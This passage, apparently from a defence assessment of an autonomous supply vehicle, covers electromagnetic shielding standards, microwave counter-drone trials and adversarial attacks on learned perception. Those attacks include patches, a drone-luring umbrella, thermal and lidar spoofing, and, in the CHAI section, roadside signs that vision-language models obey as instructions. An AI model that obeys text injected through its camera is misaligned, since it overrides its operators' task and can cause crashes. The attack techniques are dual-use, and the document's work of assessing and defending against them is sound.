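Electromagnetic energy can enter a vehicle through a "front door", which is an opening meant to receive it, such as an antenna, or through a "back door", which is an unintended path such as a seam, a plastic panel or an unshielded wire. Every radio link adds a front door. Rout and Kumar list five types of link that civilian drones use (ordinary radio, WiFi, cellular, mesh and satellite), and a vehicle may carry several as backups.

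Once inside, the energy causes surges of voltage and current in the circuits it reaches. *Nowa broń dosłownie usmaży drony. Testują mikrofalową tarczę* (2026), from the Polish technology outlet Spider's Web, lists the flight controller, satellite receiver, data link, power regulators and motor drivers among the parts of a drone that a microwave burst can damage. Microwaves can also disturb cameras, because the sensor turns light into small electrical signals. Lasers can attack the sensor directly, and Stoudt warns that commercially available ones are powerful enough.

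Each way in has its own remedy, and each remedy has a limit:

| Way in | Remedy | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Seams and lids | Conductive gaskets, closely spaced screws | Mud, rust and repairs break the metal contact |
| Cooling vents | Metal honeycomb with narrow, deep cells | Very short waves still fit through the cells |
| Power and data cables | Filter where the cable enters the box, with a surge limiter | The filter passes anything at the frequencies the cable needs |
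| Long data cables | Optical fibre, which carries no current | The converters at each end still need power cables |
| Antennas | Limiter that short-circuits excess voltage; filter for other frequencies | An attack at the receiver's own frequency gets through until the limiter acts |
| Camera windows | Fine metal mesh or a conductive coating | Some loss of light, and images that differ slightly from the training set |

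The mesh in the last row affects the learned components. If engineers add it after training the obstacle detector, they should test the detector again through the mesh, because its training images were taken without one.

Automatic restart deals with upsets that get through the other protections. A small, separate timer receives a regular signal from the main computer and briefly cuts the computer's power if the signal stops. The computer then has to load its software, check its sensors and work out where it is, perhaps without satellite navigation. If this takes three minutes, ten upsets use up the supply vehicle's 30 minutes of slack, even though nothing has burnt out. The restart also has to work without an operator, since the same attack may have disabled the radio.

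### What shielding achieves

Shielding effectiveness compares the field outside an enclosure with the field inside it:

$$SE = 20 \log_{10}\frac{E_{\text{outside}}}{E_{\text{inside}}}$$

Every 20 dB of shielding divides the field by ten, so an outside field of 50 kV/m falls to 500 V/m behind 40 dB and to 5 V/m behind 80 dB. If the supply vehicle's computer works normally in a field of 50 V/m, it needs 60 dB to survive the pulse, or 66 dB to keep the field at half that level. This is only a design estimate, because a single sharp pulse stresses circuits differently from the steady fields that laboratories use for most tests. A real acceptance test should use the pulse itself.

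The steel box that protects the computers against fragments looks like a ready-made shield. Its 6 mm walls let almost nothing through, so the openings determine the result. A common rule of thumb for a narrow gap is

$$SE_{\text{gap}} \approx 20 \log_{10}\frac{\lambda}{2L}$$

where $L$ is the length of the gap and $\lambda$ is the wavelength. Take a lid that makes no electrical contact along 5 cm between two screws. At 100 MHz, near the top of the range where a nuclear pulse has much energy, the wavelength is 3 m and the gap limits the box to about 30 dB. The field inside is then about 1,700 V/m, instead of the 5 V/m that the designer expected from an 80 dB box. Thicker steel doesn't help. At 1 GHz the same gap gives about 10 dB, and at 3 GHz it gives almost none. A box that its builders sealed well enough for a nuclear pulse can therefore be wide open to microwaves.

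An unfiltered cable can do even more harm. A metre of wire aligned with a 50 kV/m field can develop tens of thousands of volts between its ends if nothing draws current from it. If the wire passes through the wall of the box, it carries much of that surge to the circuits inside, whatever the box's rating.

Shielding can therefore be lost without anyone noticing. Frontline workshops routinely drill holes for new antenna leads, and one such hole may remove most of the shielding while the vehicle still drives normally. Unlike a hole in armour, it does not look like damage. A buyer who pays for 80 dB of shielding should also pay for a simple way to check it after repairs.

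Far from the antenna, the field strength of a microwave beam is inversely proportional to range, so 20 dB of actual shielding cuts a given weapon's effective range to a tenth. An emitter that could upset an unshielded computer at 1 km would have to come within 100 m, or within 10 m if the shielding were 40 dB. Keeping the same safe distance from a weapon with twice the range takes 6 dB more shielding, and from one with five times the range, 14 dB more.

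### Levels, tests and passing results

US military standards turn these quantities into requirements, and which standard applies depends on what the buyer is testing:

| Standard | Covers | Use for the supply vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| MIL-STD-461 | Single items of equipment and their cables | Computers, radio, sensors, motor controllers |
| MIL-STD-464 | Complete systems, including ground vehicles, aircraft, ships and spacecraft | The whole vehicle |
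| MIL-STD-188-125-1 | Fixed ground sites, against nuclear pulse | None, but it may cover the command post |
| MIL-STD-188-125-2 | Transportable ground systems, against nuclear pulse | Possibly a control station in a shelter |
| MIL-STD-3023 and MIL-STD-4023 | Military aircraft and ships, against nuclear pulse | None directly, but the method is useful |

For MIL-STD-461, a laboratory puts one piece of equipment in a shielded room, connects it as in the vehicle and exposes it to radio fields over a wide band. Field strengths are mostly between 5 and 200 V/m, depending on the platform and where the equipment is installed. Technicians also clamp a probe around each cable to drive current into the cable. The equipment passes if it works normally throughout. According to ANSI's catalogue entry for the previous edition, *MIL-STD-461G*, the standard suits enclosures no larger than an equipment rack,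 connected by separate wiring harnesses.

Revision H of MIL-STD-461 replaced the 2015 edition on 17 April 2026. It adds no new requirements and applies to programmes that start after that date, according to In Compliance Magazine's *MIL-STD-461H*, written by an industry member of the group that maintains the standard. Interference Technology's *What's New in MIL-STD-461H* predicts that adoption through procurement will take time, so assessors will continue to see certificates issued under the 2015 edition.

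Several of the changes stop laboratories from taking shortcuts. Some had saved time by clamping several cable bundles at once, which divides the current among them and so tests each one less severely. Revision H adds the word "single" so that each bundle is tested separately. It also forbids using measurement tolerances to excuse a result that fails a limit. More important for this assessment, the pulse test, RS105, applies only to equipment with an EMP requirement, according to In Compliance Magazine. A computer can therefore have a valid MIL-STD-461 certificate without ever having been exposed to a pulse.

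MIL-STD-464 requires the complete vehicle to work in a specified electromagnetic environment. The current edition appears to be revision D, of December 2020, according to a vendor's listing, Document Center's *MIL-STD-464 Electromagnetic Environmental Effects Requirements for Systems*. The standard lists external field strengths separately for ground systems, aircraft, ships and spacecraft. Some of these fields come from friendly equipment, so a vehicle that goes ashore from a warship may be exposed to its strongest field before any enemy attack. In Compliance Magazine's *MIL-STD-464D* quotes a peak of 12,667 V/m for ship operations in the main beam of transmitters, about a quarter of the peak of the nuclear test pulse.

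Revision D requires a margin of at least 6 dB for safety-critical equipment, so the stress inside the vehicle may be at most half of what the equipment can tolerate. According to the guidance, the margin covers differences between production vehicles and uncertainty in the test. It doesn't cover stronger weapons, so a buyer who expects microwave emitters to double their range has to raise the required level.

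Anyone reading a claim of compliance should ask how the supplier verified it. Revision D accepts a test, an analysis or both. Interference Technology's *Introduction to MIL-STD-464*, which covers the previous edition, says that the supplier's verification procedures contain the acceptance criteria. Two vehicles can both comply even if engineers tested one and only analysed the other, just as "live fire tested" can refer to a complete vehicle or to its components.

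Revision D makes the specialised standards in the table mandatory for any US military purchase with a nuclear pulse requirement. These standards contain detailed test protocols and pass/fail criteria. The previous edition let the buyer decide how much verification the risk justified, because of the cost. None of the specialised standards fits a vehicle that drives itself over open ground, so the assessor has to build a test from the general requirement and an Army document, cited in revision D, that adapts the 2010 edition to tanks and trucks.

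MIL-STD-188-125 dates from 1998 for fixed sites and 1999 for transportable systems, and buyers should check for later revisions. Engineers usually quote its shielding requirement as at least 80 dB up to about 1 GHz. Testers also inject pulses of current into each conductor just outside the shield. This test works for a building with known cables entering at known points, but is less suited to a small vehicle with sensors all over its hull.

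The aircraft method is a better model. As In Compliance Magazine describes it, engineers first test each piece of critical equipment to find out what it can withstand. They then expose the complete aircraft to a simulated pulse and measure the current at each connector. Finally, they inject that current plus a margin at the same connector and watch for upset or damage. On the supply vehicle, these tests would show which cables to the cameras and motors need better filters.

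Protection against microwave weapons is less settled. Revision D of MIL-STD-464 dropped the previous edition's guidance tables and sample calculations, along with wording that questioned whether such weapons were effective. The buyer has to choose a level from threat information, much of it secret, and a contract that simply cites the standard may contain no microwave requirement. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), from the Pentagon's operational test office, also calls for sustained investment in test facilities that can emulate threats from directed energy and across the electromagnetic spectrum.

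A computer under test may stay switched on and show no error while the learned detector running on it starts to miss obstacles, so the pass criterion should also cover the detector's output. The laboratory can check this by playing a recorded drive into the computer during the exposure and comparing the detector's output, frame by frame, with the output from an undisturbed run. The complete vehicle can be judged by the same pass criterion as in the fragment test, with the 30 minutes counted from the pulse.

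### Microwave weapons against drones

*Directed Energy Weapons* (2023), from the US Congress's audit office, GAO, concluded that technical and other challenges had prevented widespread operational use of directed energy weapons, including microwave weapons. Cheap drones have since given armies a reason to test microwave weapons often, and the results are the best public evidence of what microwaves do to small uncrewed vehicles.

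Britain has published the most useful official result. *British Army uses radio waves to down drone swarms*, from the defence ministry's procurement arm, DE&S, reports that soldiers in trials at Manorbier in Wales brought down two swarms in a single engagement and immobilised more than 100 drones in all. It gives a range of up to 1 km. It doesn't say how many drones were unaffected, so the success rate is unknown, and DE&S also runs the project.

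US Army soldiers fired their microwave weapon in the Philippines on 28 April 2025, in its first test in a tropical climate. Sandall (2025), in *U.S. Army conducts live-fire test of High-Powered Microwave for exercise Balikatan 2025*, quotes the battery commander's claim that they defeated drone swarms with "layered effects". A second system that can also disable drones took part, and Sandall gives no numbers, so it's unclear how much the microwaves contributed. A test at White Sands, New Mexico, in June 2026 gave a clearer result. Scoles (2026), in *The Pentagon is testing lasers and microwaves to stop drone swarms*, reports that an Army prototype based on the Leonidas weapon, from the US company Epirus, fired at a swarm of 12 drones and all 12 fell.

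Manufacturers report larger numbers. Epirus (2025) announced that Leonidas disabled all 61 drones at Camp Atterbury, Indiana, in August 2025, including 49 with one pulse. *Electromagnetic weapon zaps drone swarm in seconds* (Axios, 2025), by the only news outlet present, confirms that waves of drones fell. Epirus describes seven engagements, however, so the 61 drones were not separate trials. Seven successes in seven independent attempts are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true success rate as low as about 65 per cent. Epirus also states that it staged the event within the site's range limits and for the benefit of spectators.

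The French company Thales, which developed the British weapon, tested an improved version in April 2026. This test is better evidence in one respect, because the weapon downed 80 drones one at a time. According to Thales, each drone weighed 1 kg and the company didn't test the weapon against a swarm (Barton, 2026, *Thales tests RapidDestroyer radio frequency weapon against quadcopters*). The British defence ministry hasn't bought the weapon.

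Other claims are harder to assess. Indian Defense News reports that India's defence research organisation, the DRDO, has disabled small commercial quadcopters at up to 1 km and hopes to reach 5 km by the end of 2026 (*DRDO's Microwave Weapon Targets Drone Swarms At One-Kilometre Range, Eyes Five-Kilometre Extension*, 2026). A BAE Systems manager told Defense Daily of "really good results" but gave no figures (*BAE Systems Unveils Prototype High Power Microwave System For Killing Drone Swarms*). The US firm ThinKom took a truck-mounted microwave weapon to a US Army experiment in March 2026 (Army Recognition, *U.S. Army tests mobile microwave drone killer system for ammunition-free air defense*). The Ukrainian outlet Focus could find no footage of the results, and the weapon's range is unknown (*Армія США показала мікрохвильову гармату ThinKom проти дронів*). Rozouvan (2026) reports that the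 US Army was also testing its own demonstrator, Honey Badger, in June (*US Army-developed HPM tested in June 2026, official says*).

More systematic data may come from a year-long pilot at US bases, for which the Pentagon chose Leonidas and three lasers in October 2026. *Pentagon names 4 directed-energy weapons for counter-drone program at US bases* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that service members will operate and maintain the weapons themselves while the department records performance and cost. The general in charge has said he is sceptical of judging such weapons by cost per shot alone.

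These tests suggest that commercial-grade drones have little effective hardening against microwaves, but none of the published accounts gives the field strength at the drone or compares a hardened drone with an ordinary one. Civilian electronics typically undergo immunity tests in fields of 3 to 10 V/m, which check that they work near a phone or a transmitter mast. Small drones also tend to have plastic or carbon-fibre shells and exposed motor leads. Stoudt, who writes of a "perceived lack" of hardening, has a stake in the subject as president of a professional society for directed energy. He is more convincing when he argues that engineers can add protection cheaply during design, but that adding it to a system already in use is very expensive and often fails.

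How much hardening a small drone could carry is an open question. If 20 dB of hardening were possible within its weight limit, a weapon that works at 1 km would work against the drone only within 100 m. The 49-drone result provides very little evidence about such a drone.

It is even weaker evidence about the supply vehicle, which has a metal hull, can carry heavier filters and often has ground or trees between itself and an emitter. The vehicle may be more exposed to its own side's weapons than to the enemy's. Epirus reports that Leonidas brought down one of two drones flying close together and left the other unharmed, but a single demonstration doesn't establish how reliably operators can spare a friendly vehicle in the beam. Operators also have to recognise that the vehicle is friendly. Scoles recounts that the US military used a laser in Texas to shoot down a drone belonging to US Customs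 and Border Protection.

### From radio link to learned perception

Jamming is a far more common threat to the supply vehicle than microwave weapons, and armies have several partial remedies. A directional antenna picks up less noise from the side, and some satellite-navigation antennas can reduce their sensitivity in the direction of a jammer. A radio that hops between frequencies forces the jammer to spread its power. Encryption and authentication stop an opponent from sending false commands or, on military satellite signals, false positions, but they don't stop noise. A jammer that is close enough still breaks the link despite all these measures.

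Without satellite positioning, the vehicle has to navigate by track rotation and inertial sensors, and small errors add up. A heading error of one degree puts it 52 m off its route after 3 km, or a quarter of an hour's driving. Slow spoofing is harder to detect. If a false signal shifts the reported position by 0.1 m every second, the error reaches 60 m after ten minutes. That shift is 3 per cent of the vehicle's speed, and tracks can slip by as much in mud, so comparing the reported position with track rotation might not reveal it.

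To correct such errors without satellites, the vehicle has to recognise its surroundings, usually by comparing camera or lidar data with a stored map. To avoid obstacles without an operator, it has to interpret what the camera sees. Both tasks are mostly done by learned components. Autonomy thus makes the vehicle less dependent on a radio link, which can be jammed, but more dependent on perception that an opponent can deceive. The V2U drones without a modem are an extreme case because they have no radio link to jam.

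An example with invented figures shows why armies accept this trade. If an opponent jams half of all supply trips, a remote-controlled vehicle that fails whenever it is jammed will fail on 50 per cent of all trips. An autonomous vehicle completes a jammed trip unless its learned components make a serious mistake. If they do so on one jammed trip in ten, it loses only 5 per cent of all trips to jamming. Even if the opponent learns to deceive it on six jammed trips in ten, it loses 30 per cent, which is still better than remote control.

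But the assessor can be much more certain of a radio link's performance under jamming than of a learned component's error rate. Engineers can calculate how the link will perform against a given jammer and then check the result on a test range. The learned component's error rate can jump from one in ten to six in ten once an opponent finds the right object to place beside the road. Autonomy may therefore improve the vehicle's chances but still lower its degree of protection as measured in this assessment, because the evidence is weaker.

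Fibre-optic control is an alternative that keeps a person in charge. Both sides in Ukraine use drones that trail a thin glass fibre, which carries video and commands, so there is no radio link to jam. On a supply vehicle's 12 km route, the fibre would have to survive shellfire, the tracks of other vehicles and the vehicle's own return journey. Fibre could still make sense for the most dangerous kilometre of the route.

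Fibre-controlled and autonomous vehicles still need shielding. BAE and Epirus both claim that their microwave weapons defeat fibre-controlled drones, and DE&S describes the British weapon as effective against threats that jamming can't stop. These weapons target a vehicle's electronics, and an autonomous vehicle has more electronics than a remote-controlled one. Its cameras and computers, with their cables, add back doors through which microwave energy can enter.

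An opponent can also use jamming to prepare another attack. Without radio or satellite signals, an operator cannot correct the terrain classifier when it labels a bog as firm ground, and the vehicle has no satellite position data to check the label against. A deceptive object that an operator would have noticed on the video can then fool the vehicle without anyone intervening. DARPA, the US defence research agency, has included such combinations of electronic and machine-learning attack in its SABER programme.

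## Attacks on what the model perceives in the field

An evasion attack changes only the input to a model and leaves the vehicle's hull, electronics and software intact. It exploits differences between how models and people respond to the same input. For example, the supply vehicle's obstacle detector and terrain classifier may respond to a strange poster beside the track in a way that no person would. When jamming has cut the video link, no remote operator can see the poster.

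### How a changed input changes the answer

Suppose the obstacle detector reports a rock whenever its score exceeds 0.5, and a particular image scores 0.8. The images that score exactly 0.5 form the model's decision boundary, and an attacker hides the rock by changing the image until it crosses that boundary. Many combinations of small changes can usually do this, because the image has over a million pixel values. An attacker who knows the model's weights can calculate how each pixel affects the score, with the same mathematics used to adjust the weights during training. Without the weights, an attacker can still search by trial and error if the model's outputs are visible.

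Many laboratory experiments change every pixel of an image slightly, often too little for a person to notice. An attacker can do this only after the camera has taken the image, which requires access to the vehicle's software or data links.

An adversarial patch avoids that requirement. It is a printed or displayed pattern that fills only part of the scene, but its colours can be as strong as the printer allows. In the toy model that adds up weighted pixel values, changing every pixel in a patch that covers 2 per cent of the image by 50ε lowers the score as much as changing every pixel in the image by ε. The patch is visible, but this need not make it less effective.

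A physical object also has to work from changing positions. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a patch 1 m wide fills 100 pixels at 10 m but only 10 pixels at 100 m, where any detail finer than 10 cm disappears. From 60 degrees off to one side, it looks half as wide. Low sun, dust and printer inks alter its colours. A pattern that has to work in all these conditions is usually weaker in each of them than one designed for a single photograph. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) describes a test that varied several of these conditions, using printed patches on car roofs or on the ground around the cars. The researchers filmed the cars parked and moving, in sun and shade, from about 40 m above the ground and from a drone at about 60 m.

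A detector may fail often without causing an accident, because the planner combines many frames and data from other sensors. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) cites earlier work in which attacks could cause a missed-detection rate above 70 per cent and still have no effect on the complete driving system. An assessor should therefore check whether a reported success rate counts wrong labels, wrong commands or wrong movements.

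### What the attacker has to know

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internal parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't know them, and instead either queries the model or builds a substitute model and designs the attack against that. An attack designed against a substitute transfers if it also works on the real model.

Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 study from the US research organisation RAND, measured how much this knowledge is worth. They trained a small network to sort tiny photographs into ten classes, such as dogs and trucks. It got 73 per cent of clean images right. They then attacked it with five different levels of knowledge:

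| What the attacker has | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| The complete model | 8% |
| Its training data and its architecture | 10% |
| Its architecture only | 15% |
| Its training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

Even the least informed attacker made the classifier nearly useless, since guessing among ten classes would score 10 per cent. When the team blurred the images used to train the attacker's substitute, accuracy under attack rose only to 20 per cent. But these attacks changed every pixel directly, and the substitute had learned from the same kind of photographs as the target classifier. Zhang and colleagues warn that results may vary from case to case.

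In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) found that patterns transferred much less well between models that follow one object through a video. They scored each pattern by the share of frames in which it worked, averaged over stricter and looser definitions of success. Their most refined patterns averaged 54 per cent against the models they were designed for, but 4 per cent against other models. A simpler type of pattern, which seemed less specific to one model, scored 13 per cent against them.

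Keeping a model secret may protect it well or hardly at all, depending on how closely the attacker's substitute model resembles it. A supplier who relies on secrecy should show by experiment that attacks designed on plausible substitutes fail against the real model. Secrecy also stops helping once an opponent captures a vehicle and extracts the model from its computer.

### Pulling a tracking drone closer

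*FlyTrap*, a paper for the 2026 NDSS security conference, contains some of the best physical evidence because it tests attacks on commercially available drones that follow a person by camera. A tracking model draws a box around the person, and the flight software moves the drone to keep the box the same size. If the person walks away, the box shrinks and the drone moves forward.

The attack uses an umbrella with a printed pattern to draw a drone closer to the person it is following. When the person opens the umbrella towards the drone, the tracker's box moves to a small part of the pattern. The software takes the smaller box to mean that the person is farther away, so the drone closes in. By simple geometry, if the box shrinks to half its height, the drone halves its distance to the person.

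Xie and colleagues flew three consumer drone models ten times each, without knowledge of their internal software. The DJI Mini 4 Pro started 12 m away. It came within 9 m, the range of a net gun, in 60 per cent of flights and within 6 m in 30 per cent, but it never crashed. The DJI Neo crashed in 60 per cent of flights and the HoverAir X1 in 80 per cent, but both follow at about 2 m by default, so they had much less distance to close. With only ten flights per model, the 95 per cent confidence interval for a 60 per cent success rate runs from 26 to 88 per cent.

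Only one of the printed umbrellas fooled the commercial drones, and its pattern resembles a standing person, so it is partly a decoy. In tests on recorded video, a pattern of this type scored 42 per cent against the model it was designed for, while a plain photograph of the tracked person scored 46 per cent. Photographs did far worse when the person and location changed, so this advantage might not hold in other settings. Testing the same drones against an ordinary picture of a person would show how much the computed pattern adds.

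The white-box result is less impressive than it sounds because the drone was not flying. Two refined patterns brought it within half a metre from every starting distance, but for safety a researcher carried it forward by hand until the box regained its original size. The test shows what movement the tracker would have commanded, but leaves out wind, momentum and the rest of the flight software.

Consumer drones that follow a hiker are quite different from military ones, but Scaleout's drone software also computes range from the size of the detector's box. If a box 30 pixels high shrank to 15, a target 100 m away would appear to be 200 m away. An observation drone that comes too close can be captured, but the operator of a strike drone wants it to come closer, so the error would help a person under the umbrella only if it also spoiled the drone's aim.

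### Signs that a vehicle can read

Some developers are adding vision-language models to robots. These models take images and written instructions and output text, which the robot's software converts into actions. They may handle unfamiliar situations better than a detector limited to a fixed list of objects. But they also process any text in the camera image, so a written sign can act as an instruction.

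*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested this on GPT-4o, a commercial model from OpenAI, and InternVL, whose weights are public. A drone had to choose a safe roof for an emergency landing and, in a separate task, find a particular police car. A driving system had to decide what to do at a crossing, and a small robotic car had to stop for a vehicle in front of it. The table shows how often each model made the choice the attacker wanted. The results in the first three rows come from images that were not used to design the signs.

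| Test | GPT-4o without sign | GPT-4o with sign | InternVL without sign | InternVL with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing, simulated images | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Finding a police car, simulated images | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving, recorded street images | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robotic car, sign on the vehicle ahead | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robotic car, sign beside the route | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

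The columns without a sign show that InternVL made the attacker's choice in a third of the driving images anyway, so the sign added only 18 percentage points. GPT-4o made far fewer mistakes without a sign but followed the signs more often. Burbano and colleagues attribute its tendency to follow signs to better text recognition, so an improvement in ordinary performance may have made it more vulnerable.

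In one example from the robotic car, GPT-4o output a warning that moving forward could cause a collision, then a command to proceed because of the sign. The error arose between describing the scene and choosing an action, so a better detector would not have prevented it.

There is less evidence that the signs change how a vehicle actually moves. The robotic-car percentages appear to be based on the commands the models gave in response to photographs from the car's camera, under different lighting and with the sign in different places. The team also tested landing in a flight simulator, where the drone landed on a roof strewn with debris in 92 per cent of runs with a sign and in none without one.

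Signs also had to suit the scene. Some plain instructions failed, and both wording and appearance affected the result. A sign designed for one exact image succeeded 84 per cent of the time on that image but only 48 per cent on new ones. Signs designed for a range of images succeeded 73 per cent of the time on those images and 71 per cent on new ones. An opponent who knows the place but not the vehicle's exact approach can therefore still make an effective sign.

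That opponent needs a way to test attacks on the model beforehand, but doesn't need access to its weights. The attackers in *CHAI* could query the same model in advance and knew both the vehicle's task and its standing instructions. Anyone can query a commercial model, but attacks on a military model on a closed network are harder to test. The results also don't show how models newer than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, would respond.

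The supply vehicle's two learned components cannot follow written instructions, so these signs pose no threat to the vehicle as designed. Adding a vision-language model to handle unexpected obstacles, as has been proposed, would create that threat. It would also place a general-purpose model, tested so far on simulated images and a small robotic car, above a planner whose rules people can inspect.

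### Attacks that start inside the software

Nguyen and colleagues compared five classes of attack on small robots. They measured the effects on a Yahboom X3, a wheeled research robot with a single camera and a Jetson Orin NX computer. The robot steered towards a point that a neural network computed from images of the floor markings. They ran ten trials per attack, each with five seconds of normal driving and eight seconds under attack.

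Replacing the network's output with false steering commands had the largest effect, an average deviation of 0.72 in the robot's steering units. A repeated search for harmful pixel changes caused a deviation of 0.42, and false lane lines from a projector caused one of 0.27. Delaying or dropping camera frames cut the frame rate by about 75 per cent but changed the steering by less than 0.1. The fifth attack, which changed the pixels in a single step, had a moderate effect on steering.

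Only the projector attack works from outside the vehicle. The others require the opponent to already have access to the vehicle's software or network, as the compromised part did in the Norwegian tests on Tor. An opponent with that access has little reason to alter pixels, because false steering commands have a larger effect and need almost no computing power.

The pixel results also need caution. The attack could change each pixel value by over a fifth of the full brightness range, which is far from subtle. The repeated search began with random noise up to that limit and could then move each value only a tenth as far, so noise may explain much of the 0.42. The search ran on the robot's own computer and increased processing time by 3,360 per cent. Defenders cannot rely on such a slowdown to reveal every attack, because a printed patch puts no extra load on the vehicle's computer, and the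 projected lines caused no slowdown either.

The projector result is therefore the most relevant to the field, although it comes from a robot moving at 1 to 2 m/s under controlled artificial light. The robot had no lidar to check against and no defences. The supply vehicle doesn't follow lane lines, and daylight would wash out most projections. At night, a false edge on a track might still affect the terrain classifier.

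### Camouflage, heat and laser returns

Armies worry most about the use of these attacks to hide military vehicles from aerial detectors, but much of the research on this uses civilian cars in simulators. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) considers attacks on vehicle detection highly relevant to the military and traces them to a method that searched in simulation for paint patterns that make detectors miss a vehicle. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) tests its patterns from all around a simulated car and then on printed 1:24 scale models. A scale model photographed from 1 m fills as much of the image as a real car at 24 m, but mud, weathered paint and haze don't scale in the same way. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) acknowledges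 that camouflage designed in simulation may be difficult to use directly on real vehicles.

Zhang and colleagues came closer to a military setting by filming a full-size Jeep from a drone in the high desert. One of their three detectors was trained on aerial images of Humvees. But they had trained the detectors themselves and knew everything about them, and the Jeep was only a stand-in for a military target.

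Printed patterns are of limited use against thermal cameras, which record the heat that objects emit. Ink at the same temperature as the surface around it produces little contrast. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) points out that hot or cold materials can't simply reproduce a pattern designed for visible light. The heat a vehicle emits also changes with weather, engine load and time of day. According to *AdvDyn* (2026), most existing physical attacks on infrared detectors are static, which limits them in open surroundings. *AdvDyn* proposes a surface whose heat emission adapts to the scene.

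But thermal detectors have weaknesses too. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (2026), a survey of attacks on them, describes experiments on commercial thermal cameras whose built-in image correction can enlarge a small heat source until a detector mistakes it for an object. Mean average precision, a score that falls with both missed and false detections, dropped by about 50 per cent for pedestrians. In another experiment, a board of light bulbs costing about $5 reduced a pedestrian detector's average precision by 34.5 per cent in recorded video.

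The supply vehicle could stop unnecessarily for a false warm shape at night, or hit one of its own side's soldiers if it fails to detect them.

Lidar attacks can affect the vehicle without involving a learned component. An opponent can make nonexistent objects appear by sending laser pulses that the sensor registers as its own, or make real objects disappear by interfering with genuine returns. The hand-written routine that measures obstacle height would then correctly process false data. Although the attack enters as electromagnetic energy, a shielded box doesn't stop it because lidar has to admit light to work.

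*SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports a physical test on a ground robot with a 32-layer lidar. The attack device can follow moving targets outdoors at up to 50 m, and it caused position errors of several metres in every localisation method tested. Simulations had suggested that adding false points would work best, but in the physical test removing real points worked better, partly because the device could insert points in only 8 to 10 of the 32 layers. Large benchmarks such as *ATLAS* (2026), which applies simulated lidar attacks to recorded driving data, can compare many detectors with little effort, but the *SLAMSpoof* result suggests that their ranking of attacks may not hold outdoors.

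A position error of several metres would take the supply vehicle off a narrow track, but only if it used lidar to find its position. The current design does not, though a later version would if it added map matching to cope with jamming. The opponent would also have to keep the sensor in view. *MOBA* (2025) notes that lidar spoofing needs precisely synchronised equipment and a close line of sight. At 12 km/h, the vehicle is within 50 m of a point beside its route for about 30 seconds, and an opponent that close could use a rocket launcher instead.

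*Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes how mirrors can make lidar report an object in the wrong place or miss a real one. The mirrors need no electronics or operator.

### When sensors disagree

Combining sensors should make these attacks harder, because a single object has to deceive cameras, thermal imaging and lidar at the same time. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a printed patch, which has no effect on radar. The degree of protection depends on how the vehicle resolves conflicting sensor readings.

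According to *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, hiding an object from lidar leads to a collision only if the deception lasts long enough, the hidden object is close and moving, and lidar dominates the combined sensor result. Lidar no longer dominates if the vehicle also counts the camera's detections independently.

A simple rule for combining sensors can also help an attacker. If the software relies on the thermal camera whenever the colour image is dark, an attacker at night has to deceive only the thermal camera. In the survey of thermal attacks, mean average precision fell by about 45 per cent even for detection that combined colour and thermal images. Mirrors produce a plausible lidar object with no counterpart in the camera image, but software that treats every such mismatch as an attack may also react to ordinary reflections from puddles and windows.

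If its sensors seriously disagree, the supply vehicle's safest response would usually be to stop. An opponent who wants it stationary may therefore need to deceive only one sensor.

### The case for scepticism

Zhang and colleagues concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to US military systems than academic research implies. In their scenario, a force uses AI to search aerial images, radar images and intercepted signals for a valuable target. The enemy can't alter the image files without breaking into the network, and once inside it could do more destructive things. The enemy therefore has to alter the scene itself.

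The Jeep experiment showed how difficult that is. Patches inserted digitally into test images reduced detection to nearly zero. Printed patches on the Jeep disrupted the detectors' bounding boxes at lower altitudes but stopped working above about 100 feet (30 m), where the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. The researchers estimated that a patch might have to be at least as large as a football field to work against surveillance aircraft much farther away. A patch that size could protect a fixed site but not a moving vehicle.

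Simple methods also sometimes worked better than sophisticated ones. In a test of speaker-recognition software, carefully computed noise reduced accuracy from 82 to 70 per cent, while ordinary static reduced it to 56 per cent and a lower sampling rate to 32 per cent. In simulated radar images, reflectors placed on vehicles cut the detector's precision score from 57 to 32 per cent, but retraining the detector restored it to 56 per cent. Once the defender notices an attack, engineers may need days to weeks to develop a software fix, but only hours to install it.

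Newer physical attacks weaken the argument that attackers need detailed knowledge of the model. Xie and colleagues fooled consumer drones without access to their software, and Burbano and colleagues needed only to query the model. The RAND team's small classifier was nearly as easy to attack with no knowledge of it as with full knowledge. However, most of the umbrellas failed on the commercial drones, so black-box attacks can work but are unreliable.

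RAND's result on distance is sound for aerial surveillance but is weak evidence about ground vehicles. The supply vehicle needs about nine seconds to cover 30 m, and it makes most of its decisions about obstacles within that range. A roadside patch would be large and legible in its camera image when it makes those decisions. The positive results in *FlyTrap* and on the robotic car in *CHAI* also come from short distances.

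Zhang and colleagues also calculated that an attack with 99 per cent success would still let a detector identify the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds at 30 frames per second. They acknowledge that this assumes errors in different frames are independent. But successive frames are nearly identical, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next. Even if the figure is right, the supply vehicle would travel 11 m between detections.

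An opponent rarely knows when a surveillance aircraft will pass or from which angle, but a supply vehicle on a surveyed route passes the same places repeatedly. The opponent can leave a patch at one of those places until the vehicle arrives, though rain and mud will damage the patch in the meantime and a patrol may find it.

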